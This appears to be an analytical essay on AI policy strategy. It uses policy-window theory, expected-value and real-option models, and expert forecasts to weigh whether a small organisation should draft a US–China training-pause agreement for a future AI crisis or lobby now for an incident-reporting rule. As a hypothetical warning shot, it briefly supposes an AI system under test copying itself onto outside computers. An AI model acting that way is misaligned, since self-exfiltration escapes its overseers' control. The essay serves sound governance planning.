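# How much it is worth to prepare for an AI crisis that may not come

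## Crisis preparation, warning shots and policy windows

Some people who work on AI policy want governments to agree on limits to the most dangerous kinds of AI development, and many of them doubt governments will agree on much until something goes badly wrong. An organisation that shares this doubt can still prepare by drafting agreements, building contacts between officials and paying for tools that would let countries check on each other, so that a good response is ready when governments want one. But the crisis may never come, or may come too late to matter, and the money could have gone to a smaller measure with a fair chance of passing today.

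Suppose a small organisation has a one-year budget that can fund only one of two projects well. The first is to draft an agreement under which the US and China would pause their largest training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models) after a serious accident. The draft may go unused for years and then matter a great deal in a single month. The second is to lobby one legislature for a modest rule, such as requiring AI developers to report serious incidents within a few days. The rule would probably do a little good soon. The better choice depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured directly.

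### The basic terms

A *warning shot* is an event short of irreversible catastrophe that makes extreme AI risks salient to the public or to decision-makers. Suppose an AI system under test copies itself onto outside computers and engineers need three days to remove it. This is a warning shot if the news reaches ministers and frightens them. However alarming the technical facts, it is not a warning shot if the company keeps the episode quiet or newspapers treat it as an ordinary software bug.

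A *policy window* is a limited period in which a major policy change that was politically impossible becomes possible. Windows can open without a disaster, for example in the months after an election, when a new government has a recent mandate and promises to keep. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) cites a quantitative study of Canadian politics in which elections were the most frequent source of windows.

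A *usable crisis* is one that opens a policy window for restraint or coordination on AI while there is still time to act. For example, if AI trading programs froze markets in several countries for a week, and Washington and Beijing responded by opening talks on shared limits while people could still switch off every AI system in service, the crisis would be usable. The same freeze would not be usable if it opened a window for the opposite of restraint by pushing each government to build stronger AI of its own. Nor would it be usable if it came after the *deadline*, the point past which a new agreement could no longer prevent the harm its drafters had in mind.

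*Crisis preparation is* work done before a crisis, such as the draft US–China agreement above, so that governments can adopt a good response quickly. *Immediate policy* is work on laws, standards or agreements that governments could adopt under current political conditions, such as the reporting rule. The two overlap somewhat. A reporting rule that passes this year would also give officials early news of the next accident, so part of its value is preparation.

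### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who tried to explain in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* why the US federal government takes up some issues and ignores others. He built on a 1972 model by Cohen, March and Olsen, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move through an organisation separately and meet partly by chance.

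Kingdon sorted this activity into three streams, which *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes for present-day policymakers. The *problem stream* is the recognition that a condition calls for government action. The *policy stream* is the development of proposals, mostly by analysts and specialists. The *politics stream* is the political environment, including elections, interest-group campaigns and shifts in public mood. A policy window is an often brief chance to join the three. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) uses Kingdon's term *policy entrepreneurs* for the people who join the streams and who put a lot of time, energy and resources into promoting a change.

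The streams move at very different speeds. Attention can shift to a new problem in a day, but Cairney says a workable proposal for major change takes years or decades, because specialists and officials have to circulate, criticise and amend it until enough of them accept it. Kingdon therefore concluded, in a passage Cairney quotes, that once the window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Successful advocates keep a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Even so, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone can exploit them.

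A crisis acts mainly on the problem stream, by making a danger vivid and weakening the argument that it is speculative. It does not produce treaty text or trained inspectors. It also affects the politics stream, but less dependably. The public mood may swing, and a minister may need to look active, but the rivalry between two states and the commercial interests of the companies will usually remain. Signé cites Birkland's 1998 finding that *focusing events* (accidents and other sudden events that push an issue to the front) do not automatically open windows. The result depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. The causes of an AI crisis may be unclear. After a market freeze, for example, experts could argue for months about whether the fault lay with the model, the bank that used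 it or an outside attacker.

Signé describes a later version of the theory, by Herweg and colleagues, that splits the policy window in two. During an *agenda window*, a problem is paired with a proposal. During a *decision window*, politicians adopt the proposal or drop it, and vetoes and party numbers affect the outcome. Øvald revised this in 2024, arguing that the first window produces only a commitment to do something and that bargaining over the content comes afterwards. If Øvald is right, a draft agreement helps most between the two windows, after leaders have promised to act but before they have decided how.

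Kingdon's theory may not apply well to AI treaties. He studied a single national government, and only eight of the 41 later applications on one illustrative list that Cairney uses dealt with international policy. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that scholars apply the framework loosely and do not share definitions of its main concepts. Cairney also reports an exception from Hall's 1993 work on Britain, which identified rare crises that discredited the old ideas along with the people who held them. In those cases, the slow work of making a proposal acceptable no longer seemed necessary. A large enough AI crisis might have the same effect, and a group with a week-old idea might then do as well as one with a five-year-old draft. Kingdon's account makes it reasonable to believe that ready proposals help, but it includes no estimate of how much.

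Research on policy windows gives some guidance on what a small organisation can control. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs in US federal politics to surfers waiting for a big wave. Later studies of cities and other small systems, which Cairney reviews, found people who could influence all three streams at once, for example in a Canadian town's emergency planning or London's road congestion charge. An agreement between the US and China would be on a much larger scale, so the organisation in the example does best to treat the arrival of a crisis as a matter of chance and choose what to have ready.

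### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about the chatbot, treats the launch as a focusing event, although it was not an accident or disaster. In the study's account, the launch let people try the technology for themselves and argue about its potential, and Microsoft spread it further by building it into widely used products. This drew attention to AI as a policy problem, but the policy results in Brussels were quite different from those at the international level.

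The European Union already had a bill in progress, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Its rules depended on how people used an AI system, so software for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. The proposal did not deal well with general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group where Uuk works, pointed out this gap in a consultation in August 2021, as did others. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested treating such models separately, and France kept raising the issue through 2022. ChatGPT then made the gap, in Uuk's words, "politically impossible to ignore". In June 2023 the European Parliament backed a dedicated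 set of rules for the models underneath products like ChatGPT, and negotiators agreed on the law that December. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover.

Uuk helped to shape these provisions and so has some stake in the claim that early warnings helped. But the dates support it, because officials had been discussing the gap for more than a year before the public took notice.

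No comparable draft was ready at the international level. A year after the launch, on November 1 and 2, 2023, the UK hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but committed to little in response. They resolved to cooperate, encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans, and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The declaration is not binding, sets no limit on development, provides for no inspections or penalties, and accepts that national approaches may differ. This looks a lot like Øvald's commitment without a proposal. Cairney describes the same pattern in British domestic policy, where ministers responded to an ill-defined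 problem with an answer too vague to implement.

Preparation may not explain why the European Union, which had a draft, got a law while the Bletchley summit, which had none, got a declaration. The EU has a parliament that can pass binding rules and a commission that can enforce them. The summit had neither, and any duty it created would have needed the consent of two rivals, Washington and Beijing. Even a finished treaty might have changed nothing. The summit shows more clearly that a sharp rise in attention can bring both governments to the same meeting without creating any obligations.

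### Risk Awareness Moments

It is debatable whether ChatGPT was a warning shot. It made AI salient, but it is less clear whether it made *extreme risks* from AI salient, or to whom. In 2023 the researcher Oliver Guest proposed the term *Risk Awareness Moment*, or Ram, for the point after which some relevant audience is so concerned about extreme AI risks that extreme measures against them become "possible, though not inevitable". Guest means measures that people would ordinarily find very burdensome, which could include national regulation, action by a country's security services, or agreements between countries or between AI companies.

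A warning shot is an event, while a Ram is a change in what a group of people believe. An AI failure could cause a Ram, but so could a new book about the risks, or concern that spreads from colleague to colleague. The change may be sudden, or it may build up with no single event behind it. It also matters which group changes its beliefs. A Ram among the heads of a few AI companies might be enough for a pact between those companies, while a new law would need one among government officials and perhaps voters too. Because a warning shot and a Ram can each happen without the other, anyone who estimates the chance of a policy window by counting accidents will miss some windows and include some accidents that leave the people in power unmoved.

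Guest does not think that a Ram is enough to produce action, even among very influential people. One obstacle is time, because many of the measures that specialists favour are hard to carry out quickly, and an AI system capable of a frightening disaster may be only a little weaker than one capable of an irreversible catastrophe. Another is that leaders who come to understand the dangers of advanced AI may also come to understand its benefits, and decide that they are worth the risk. Finally, governments that both want limits may still fail to agree on them because each expects the other to cheat. Having a text drafted before a crisis saves time, and tools for checking compliance might ease the fear of cheating, but neither does much to change the mind of a leader who has considered the risks and wants the benefits anyway.

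Guest adds that some audiences may never have a risk awareness moment (Ram). For example, AI could advance so fast that the general public has no chance to change its mind before the outcome is settled.

### The quantities to estimate

Some analysts expect the rivalry between the US and China to delay coordination on AI until there is a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, though it does not call crises desirable. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, holds that an agreement is already in every country's rational interest, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026).

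The organisation with one year's budget needs only rough estimates of a few quantities, not a general answer to that dispute, but it will find little published help. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* examines how researchers and advocates should position themselves to influence policy when a crisis opens a window, and reports that very little work exists on the question, even outside AI.

The first number is the chance that a usable crisis occurs before the deadline. The second is the length of the window, which matters only relative to the time governments would need to adopt the prepared response. Three months is plenty for a short agreement on sharing accident information but probably far too short for a treaty with inspections.

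The *marginal effect of preparation* is how much added preparation changes the chance of a good outcome, given that a usable crisis occurs. It can be small even if a crisis is certain, because other groups may already have written good drafts, officials may be able to improvise something nearly as good, or the two governments may reject any text regardless of quality.

The value of spending the same year on immediate policy depends on how much the lobbying raises the chance that the reporting rule passes, and on how much risk the rule would remove. The organisation also has to judge how much more a strong international agreement is worth than a reporting rule in one country, to decide whether a small chance of the agreement is worth more than a good chance of the rule.

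## Writing the bet as an expected value and as an option

The organisation can compare its two projects by working out the *expected value* of each, which is the chance that the project makes a difference multiplied by what that difference is worth. The inputs below are illustrations, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Start with the draft agreement. Let p be the chance that a usable crisis occurs before the deadline. Let s0 be the chance that governments reach a good agreement after such a crisis without the organisation's draft, and s1 the chance that they reach one with it. B is the value of a good agreement, in any unit the organisation likes, such as percentage points of catastrophic risk removed. Then:

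Value of preparation = p × (s1 − s0) × B

The middle term is the marginal effect of preparation. If the two governments have a 30% chance of signing a good agreement without help and a 35% chance with the organisation's draft, the organisation can take credit for only the five-point increase.

For the reporting rule, let r be the amount by which a year of lobbying raises the chance that the rule passes, and b the value of the rule:

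Value of immediate policy = r × b

The break-even probability, p*, is the value of p that makes the two equal:

p* = r × b / ((s1 − s0) × B)

Suppose that lobbying adds 2 percentage points to the chance of passage, that the rule is worth a fifth as much as the agreement (b = 0.2B), and that preparation adds 5 points to the chance of a good agreement after a crisis. Then p* = (0.02 × 0.2) / 0.05, which is 8%. The organisation should write the draft if it thinks a usable crisis is more likely than that, and lobby otherwise.

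B cancels out, so the organisation only has to estimate how much the rule is worth relative to an agreement. If it has a tenth of the influence it imagines in both arenas, the break-even probability is still 8%. That probability changes if the organisation misjudges its influence in only one arena, as this table shows for r = 2%.

| Marginal effect of preparation | Rule worth 5% of the agreement | Rule worth 20% | Rule worth 50% |
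|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| 5 points | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| 10 points | 1% | 4% | 10% |

In the top right corner, preparing would only be as good as not preparing, even if a crisis were certain. Under the original rule, which is worth a fifth as much as the agreement, preparing can never be the better choice if its marginal effect is below 0.4 points.

The formula assumes that the draft has no value unless a crisis comes and that the lobbying has no value as preparation. If the year of lobbying also added one percentage point to the chance of a good agreement after a crisis, for example through the contacts it built with officials, the break-even probability would rise from 8% to 10%. The formula correctly leaves out the damage done by the crisis, because neither project makes the crisis more or less likely. Someone can therefore believe that AI crises are terrible on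 balance and still think it worth preparing for one.

### Adding time

A single figure for p hides a race between the crisis, the drafting and the deadline. The simplest way to model the race is to suppose that usable crises arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) a year. The chance that none has arrived after t years is then e^(−λt), where e is the constant 2.718. If the draft takes m years to finish and the deadline is T years away, the first crisis finds the draft ready when it comes after m and before T. The chance of that is:

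e^(−λm) − e^(−λT)

If a usable crisis comes once every five years on average (λ = 0.2), drafting takes a year and the deadline is in five years, the chance that the first crisis comes after the draft is ready and before the deadline is 0.819 − 0.368, or about 45%. The chance that it comes while the organisation is still writing is 18%, and the chance that no crisis comes before the deadline is 37%.

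The calculation counts only the first crisis, assuming that governments' response to it settles policy until the deadline. If they would be just as open to a draft after a later crisis, the figure rises from 45% to 55%. But λ is the rate of usable crises only. If frightening AI accidents happen at a rate of 0.2 a year and only one in five makes governments open to restraint, λ is 0.04 and the 45% falls to 14%.

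The deadline is uncertain too, and using its average makes preparation look better than it is. An organisation that thinks two years and eight years are equally likely should calculate the result for each and average the two, which gives 38%. Using the average deadline of five years gives 45%.

Prepared material also goes stale. Officials change jobs, and a text written around one generation of AI models may not fit the next. Let δ (delta) be the yearly rate at which the draft loses value after completion, so that a fraction e^(−δ(t−m)) remains at time t. The chance that the first crisis falls in any short interval dt is λe^(−λt)dt. Multiplying the two and adding up every interval from m to T gives:

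∫ₘᵀ λe^(−λt) × e^(−δ(t−m)) dt = λ/(λ+δ) × [e^(−λm) − e^(−λT−δ(T−m))]

With δ = 0.3, a draft loses half its value in a little over two years. The result is 0.4 × (0.819 − 0.111), or about 28%. This is the 45% chance that a crisis comes after the draft is finished, weighted by how much of the draft is still useful. It replaces p in the first formula. On these inputs preparation is worth 0.014B, three and a half times the 0.004B that the lobbying is worth. That advantage disappears if only one accident in five is usable, because the weighted figure is then 8.4%, almost exactly the break-even probability.

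The weighted figure depends heavily on how quickly the draft is finished. Finishing in six months would raise it from 28% to 32%. Moving the deadline from five years to ten would also raise it to 32%. The gain is no larger because the draft has lost more than three-quarters of its value by year six, so little of it would be useful in a late crisis. A draft that took three years, which is quick by Kingdon's standards, would lower the figure to 14%.

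*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes guesses for δ. It models how a funder should spread its spending over the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Its central guess is that influence over AI development, which includes both personal connections and policies passed, fades at a rate of 0.25 a year, a half-life of 2.8 years, with a 90% range of 0.15 to 3. In the example, the central guess gives a weighted figure of 30%, the slow end gives 35%, and the fast end gives 5%, which is below break-even. The paper's guess for technical research is a much slower rate of 0.03, which would give 43%. A treaty text probably ages more like research, and a set of contacts in two foreign ministries more like influence. The contacts therefore need yearly upkeep, which the organisation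 should count as part of the cost.

### Preparation as an option

An option is a right, bought in advance, to take an action later if conditions make it worthwhile. A familiar example is a call option on a share. The buyer pays a *premium* for the right to buy the share at a fixed *exercise price* until the option expires. If the share never rises above that price, the buyer loses only the premium.

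Economists apply the same reasoning to factories, mines and other projects under the name *real options*. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty is a standard reference, but Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), has a simple example. A firm can build a widget factory for $800, which it can never recover. The factory makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now earns an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises earns an expected $386 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, and a firm without the right to build would pay up to $386 to get it.

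A wider spread of outcomes makes the right to wait more valuable. If the price could move to $180 or $20, the average would still be $100 and building at once would still earn $300. But the right to wait would be worth $536, because the firm collects more in the good case and still builds nothing in the bad one.

For the draft agreement, the premium is the year's budget plus the cost of keeping the draft current. By paying it, the organisation gives up the lobbying. The option expires at the deadline. Exercising it means presenting the draft to governments once a usable crisis has created an opportunity, and the exercise price is the staff time, favours and credibility used in doing so. If no crisis comes, the organisation loses the premium.

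The first formula leaves out the organisation's option to look at the crisis before deciding whether to use the draft. Suppose the draft would add 15 points to the chance of a good agreement in half of all usable crises and subtract 5 points in the other half, perhaps because it regulates training runs and the accident had nothing to do with training. Pushing the draft every time would add 5 points on average, while pushing it only where it fitted would add 7.5 and lower the break-even probability from 8% to about 5%. To gain from this, though, the organisation has to tell a good fit from a bad one in the first confused days and be willing to leave a year's work unused.

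Environmental economists have a concept with a confusingly similar name. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year looked at choices like whether to build on a piece of wild land, where building is permanent and nobody yet knows what the land will be worth if left alone. *Quasi-option value*, as the OECD defines it, is the value of the information that someone gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the gap between two ways of choosing. With D for the future benefit of developing the land and W for the future benefit of leaving it wild, it comes to:

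E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

E is the expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect from learning the true values before picking the better use, and the second is what the owner can expect from picking today based on the averages. Suppose development will certainly be worth 12, and the wild land will be worth either 0 or 20, with equal chances. An owner who decides today develops and gets 12. An owner who waits gets 20 half the time and 12 the other half, or 16 on average, so the quasi-option value is 4. Fisher argues that this is formally the same quantity as the option value in Dixit and Pindyck, though later economists have disputed how far the two agree in practical decisions.

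In both versions the gain comes from holding back, but an organisation that spends its budget on a draft is paying now for an ability it does not yet have. Quasi-option value would matter more to a legislature deciding whether to delay an AI law that would be hard to undo. It could also support the agreement itself, since a pause on the largest training runs would give people time to learn more before taking a step they could not reverse.

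Preparing for an AI crisis differs from holding a financial option in several ways. Pindyck prices the widget option by combining it with a bet against widgets so that the risks cancel, which works only if people trade widgets or an asset whose price moves exactly with theirs. Nobody trades an asset that tracks the chance of a US–China agreement on AI. When there is no such asset, Pindyck calculates the expected value of each strategy and chooses the highest. The formulas for p and λ already do this, so option theory cannot produce a price that they don't.

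The holder of a share option can also exercise it alone, whereas the draft needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing. Getting that consent is most of the difficulty of the bet. The estimate of s1 should account for it, and s1 may be barely higher than s0 however good the draft is.

Companies that want subsidies and officials who want faster military AI can use the same window to bring their own proposals. They may even borrow the organisation's draft, keep the passages on cooperation and drop the inspections. If the draft ends up in a worse agreement, it can do harm beyond the money spent on it, whereas the buyer of a share option can lose only the premium.

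### The numbers people have offered

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, once guessed at the probability of warning shots, calling the guesses very low-confidence and unstable. Bensinger counted only disasters about as sudden as the attacks of September 11, 2001, and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly. The guesses were 12% that such a disaster ever happens, 6% that one happens more than six years before AGI destroys or saves the world, and 10% that one happens in the last six years before that point. The last two figures add up to more than 12% because both kinds could occur.

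Bensinger then imagined that AGI would arrive in 2050 with a 1% chance of things going well, and estimated that a warning shot in 2023 would have an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance of making the situation a lot worse and a 3% chance of making it a lot better. Strict rules might slow the most careful developers but not the reckless ones. Frightened people might rush into bad policies that are hard to remove. A disaster could also convince governments that AI is powerful and that they need more of it.

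Taken at face value, these guesses make the bet a losing one. A 12% chance of a warning shot and a 3% chance that it helps give a p of about 0.4%, a twentieth of the break-even figure. But the guesses also give a warning shot a 12% chance of provoking a harmful reaction, four times its chance of helping, and the first formula ignores the value of preparing for that. A group with contacts and arguments ready might do more good by stopping a bad law than by passing a good treaty. A fuller formula would add the chance of a crisis that provokes a harmful response, times the amount by which preparation makes that response less likely, times the harm avoided. Bensinger instead concludes that people should set warning shots aside and work on changes they can bring about themselves, such as an excellent podcast that shifts how AI researchers talk about the risks.

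The same guesses give a rough estimate of B. In a more hopeful scenario, with AGI in 2050 and a 10% chance of success, Bensinger thought ten more years would double the chance to 20%. An agreement that added those years would then raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points. With the illustrative inputs, the organisation's draft would be worth about 0.14 of a percentage point.

A crisis may also reveal how dangerous AI already is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, experts considered a warning shot in which AI systems take basic freedoms from many people by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. They rated human extinction from AI by 2100 more than twice as likely if this happened as if it did not. Only four to six experts answered each question, and their forecasts combine what the event would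 reveal about AI with its effect on policy. Still, an organisation should estimate B and T for a world in which the crisis has happened, because there may then be more risk for an agreement to remove and less time to reach one.

A more optimistic calculation came in reply to Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, which doubts that governments would respond well to an AI disaster, given how little they did about future biological risks after COVID-19. The forecaster who replied asked how likely it was that warning shots would turn a future headed for doom into a flourishing one, and multiplied four rough guesses:

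- 75% that at least one warning shot happens
- 50% that people working on AI safety have a good plan for it
- 35% that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out
- 5% that the plan then tips the balance

The product is 0.66%, which the forecaster considered high for a single route to reducing AI risk. The chance of having a good plan is a separate factor in the calculation, so the calculation also gives a value for preparing one. Work that raised that chance from 50% to 60% would add 0.13 percentage points to the chance of a flourishing future. An immediate policy project would have to add more than that to be a better use of the same effort.

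One campaigner argued that a crash in the market for AI companies was worth preparing for even if it was highly unlikely. The campaigner expected that in a crash funding would dry up, the press would turn hostile and executives would lose political influence. For a short time, environmentalists, artists, workers and AI safety groups might then together win limits on computing power and stronger product liability. *Preparing for a warning shot* likewise argues for getting ready without claiming that a warning shot is likely.

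Whether a crisis is too unlikely to prepare for depends on the other terms. With the earlier figures for the reporting rule, a crash with a 3% chance would justify a year's work only if the work raised the chance of a good result by more than 13 percentage points. The result might also be worth less than a treaty, because the campaigner expects rules aimed at AGI to be harder to pass once the public has stopped believing in it. But a crash requires no disaster, and it would probably slow the training of new models and push the deadline back. Unlikely windows can also add up. Unlike the draft treaty, a bill that caps computing power might suit both a crash and an accident. If the chances of the two were 4% and 5%, neither alone would reach the break-even figure of 8%, but together they would exceed it.

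### Fuller calculations

No published work appears to make the full comparison for AI, from the chance of a usable crisis to the value of the same effort spent on immediate policy, but parts of it exist. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run a workshop on how governments might respond to AI warning shots, with five or six forecasters on a typical question. The campaign group ControlAI estimates the cost of acting now in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence), but the group acknowledges in a footnote that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling.

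Cook and Corlouer built the most complete model for AI. In it, a funder divides its money between research and influence, which together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model averages that chance over AGI's possible arrival dates. It can also include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and quickly spends some of its remaining money. An alarm that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months raised the model's measure of success by 36%.

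In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who expects an alarm should spend faster beforehand rather than save up for it. Cook and Corlouer assume that money spent after the alarm achieves little. In normal times, doubling the research budget makes research grow 23% faster, but after the alarm, the same doubling adds only about 4%. A critic pointed out that the comparison between the two periods can depend on whether money is measured in, say, dollars or millions of dollars, because the equations raise spending to different powers before and after the alarm.

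The organisation can't use the model to make its choice. The model combines personal contacts and enacted laws into one stock of influence, so it can't compare them. It also assumes that spending doesn't affect when AGI arrives, so it leaves out the main purpose of an agreement to pause training, which is to delay AGI. And it needs about 40 inputs, some of which Cook thought about for only five minutes.

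Pandemic research offers a better example of a finished calculation. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, compared building vaccine factories in advance with waiting until a pandemic starts. They estimated the relative frequency of small and large epidemics from records going back to 1600, and the current arrival rate from the past 20 years, seven of which had a detectable epidemic. From these they calculated about a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19. Adding up deaths, lost output and lost schooling, they put the expected cost of future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year.

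They then priced a programme that would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, enough to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. After costs, it was worth over $500 billion more than waiting. In the AI bet, the arrival rate of new viruses corresponds to λ, the yearly $5 billion to upkeep against δ, and the months saved on vaccination to s1 − s0.

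Even with 476 recorded epidemics to work from, Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of yearly losses ranged from about $350 billion to over $2.1 trillion, depending on the assumptions. There is no comparable record of AI crises. A country can also benefit from vaccine factories without a rival's consent. The United States would gain an estimated $61 billion by building its own even if no other country joined in, whereas a draft US–China agreement is worth nothing unless both countries sign it.

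## Estimating the chance of a usable crisis

The organisation now needs to estimate p and compare it with the break-even probability of 8%. Nobody can count past AI crises the way economists counted past epidemics, so the estimate has to rely on judgement. Estimating p is easier in two steps: first the chance that AI causes a seriously harmful event before the deadline, then the chance that such an event would be usable. Forecasters have published many estimates for the first step but hardly any for the second.

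### Forecasts of harmful events

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the ninth survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has the most useful recent figures. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

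Those numbers cover almost 25 years, while the deadline in the running example is five years away. The institute also asked when the event would happen if it happened at all. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' overall median of 62% gives about a 16% chance of the event by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The method is rough, but it shows that most of the 62% falls after the organisation's deadline.

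A 16% chance over five years is a little over 3% a year. The earlier illustration assumed an arrival rate of 20% a year for usable crises alone. Based on the LEAP numbers, that was far too high, unless most usable crises come from something other than AI doing this much harm.

The two halves of the LEAP threshold are also very unequal. A bad train crash can kill fifty people, while $100 billion is more than most natural disasters cost. An AI system that mismanaged railway signals could therefore meet the threshold without making anyone worry about extreme risks. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They thought transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon were somewhat less likely.

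In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion of damage (in 2021 dollars) before 2032. On a similar question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, they gave a 40% chance, up from 25% in an earlier forecast. Both questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, so they exclude attacks that a person orders an AI to carry out and accidents caused by human negligence.

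The 80% does not conflict with LEAP's 16%, because it is for a loss of $1 billion rather than $100 billion. The 40% from Metaculus is harder to reconcile with LEAP's figure. Its threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion is higher than LEAP's for both deaths and losses, and the question excludes deliberate attacks, which LEAP's forecasters clearly had in mind. The event should therefore be less likely than LEAP's over the same period, yet the Metaculus estimate is more than twice as high. The estimates came from different people, several months apart, and neither group had a series of past events to check its estimate against.

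Metaculus also asks about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In June 2026, it showed a 25% chance that such a catastrophe, if one occurs, would come from a failure of AI, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by 95% or more. LEAP asked experts how likely such a catastrophe is. Their median forecast was 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%, respectively.

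An event of that size would leave few governments able to negotiate, so it adds almost nothing to p. The difference between the slow and rapid scenarios is more relevant, because faster progress makes harmful events more likely but also brings the deadline closer. An organisation that combines the accident rate from the rapid scenario with the deadline from the slow one will overestimate p.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT, set a lower threshold for catastrophe than the death of a tenth of humanity. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm within five years. Such harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. After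 each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their own.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no further precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, both fell to about 12%.

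Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because they did not ask about the risks jointly and the outcomes are probably correlated. A single disaster might involve dangerous capabilities, a cyberattack and reckless competition. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks in the study overlapped completely, the chance would be 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk alone.

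Many of these catastrophes would not look like crises either. The estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% even with precautions for both inequality and unemployment and environmental harm, but $100 billion of losses from either could build up over years without any single event that prompted an emergency response. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after pilot testing because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, where they may be especially worried, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

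| Forecast | What has to happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | 62% |
| Same event, multiplied out from the experts' answers | Same | 2031 | About 16% |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 40% |
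| Saeri and colleagues, likeliest single risk | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | September 2030 | 21.5% |

The LEAP and Metaculus questions suit the organisation's purposes better than the MIT ones because they are about events. But a forecast for 100 deaths is a poor guide to whether ministers will be frightened, and an event the public barely notices can meet the damage threshold.

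### What makes an event usable

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce effective action. It must be *likely* enough to happen, and *timely*, coming while prevention is still possible. It must be *visceral*, so that people notice it, and *sudden*, because people get used to harm that builds up gradually. It must be *unexpected*, since an event that everyone predicted gives people no reason to reconsider. People must *attribute* it to AI, rightly or wrongly. It must provoke a *backlash* against AI development, though it could easily provoke enthusiasm for more. And a *response* must be available, meaning a well-developed policy with well-placed advocates.

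The last condition should stay out of p. The organisation's draft is an attempt to make a response available, and the gap between s0 and s1 already accounts for that. Including the condition in p would count the same difficulty twice. The MIRI researchers also leave it out when they assess particular events, because it depends little on which event occurs.

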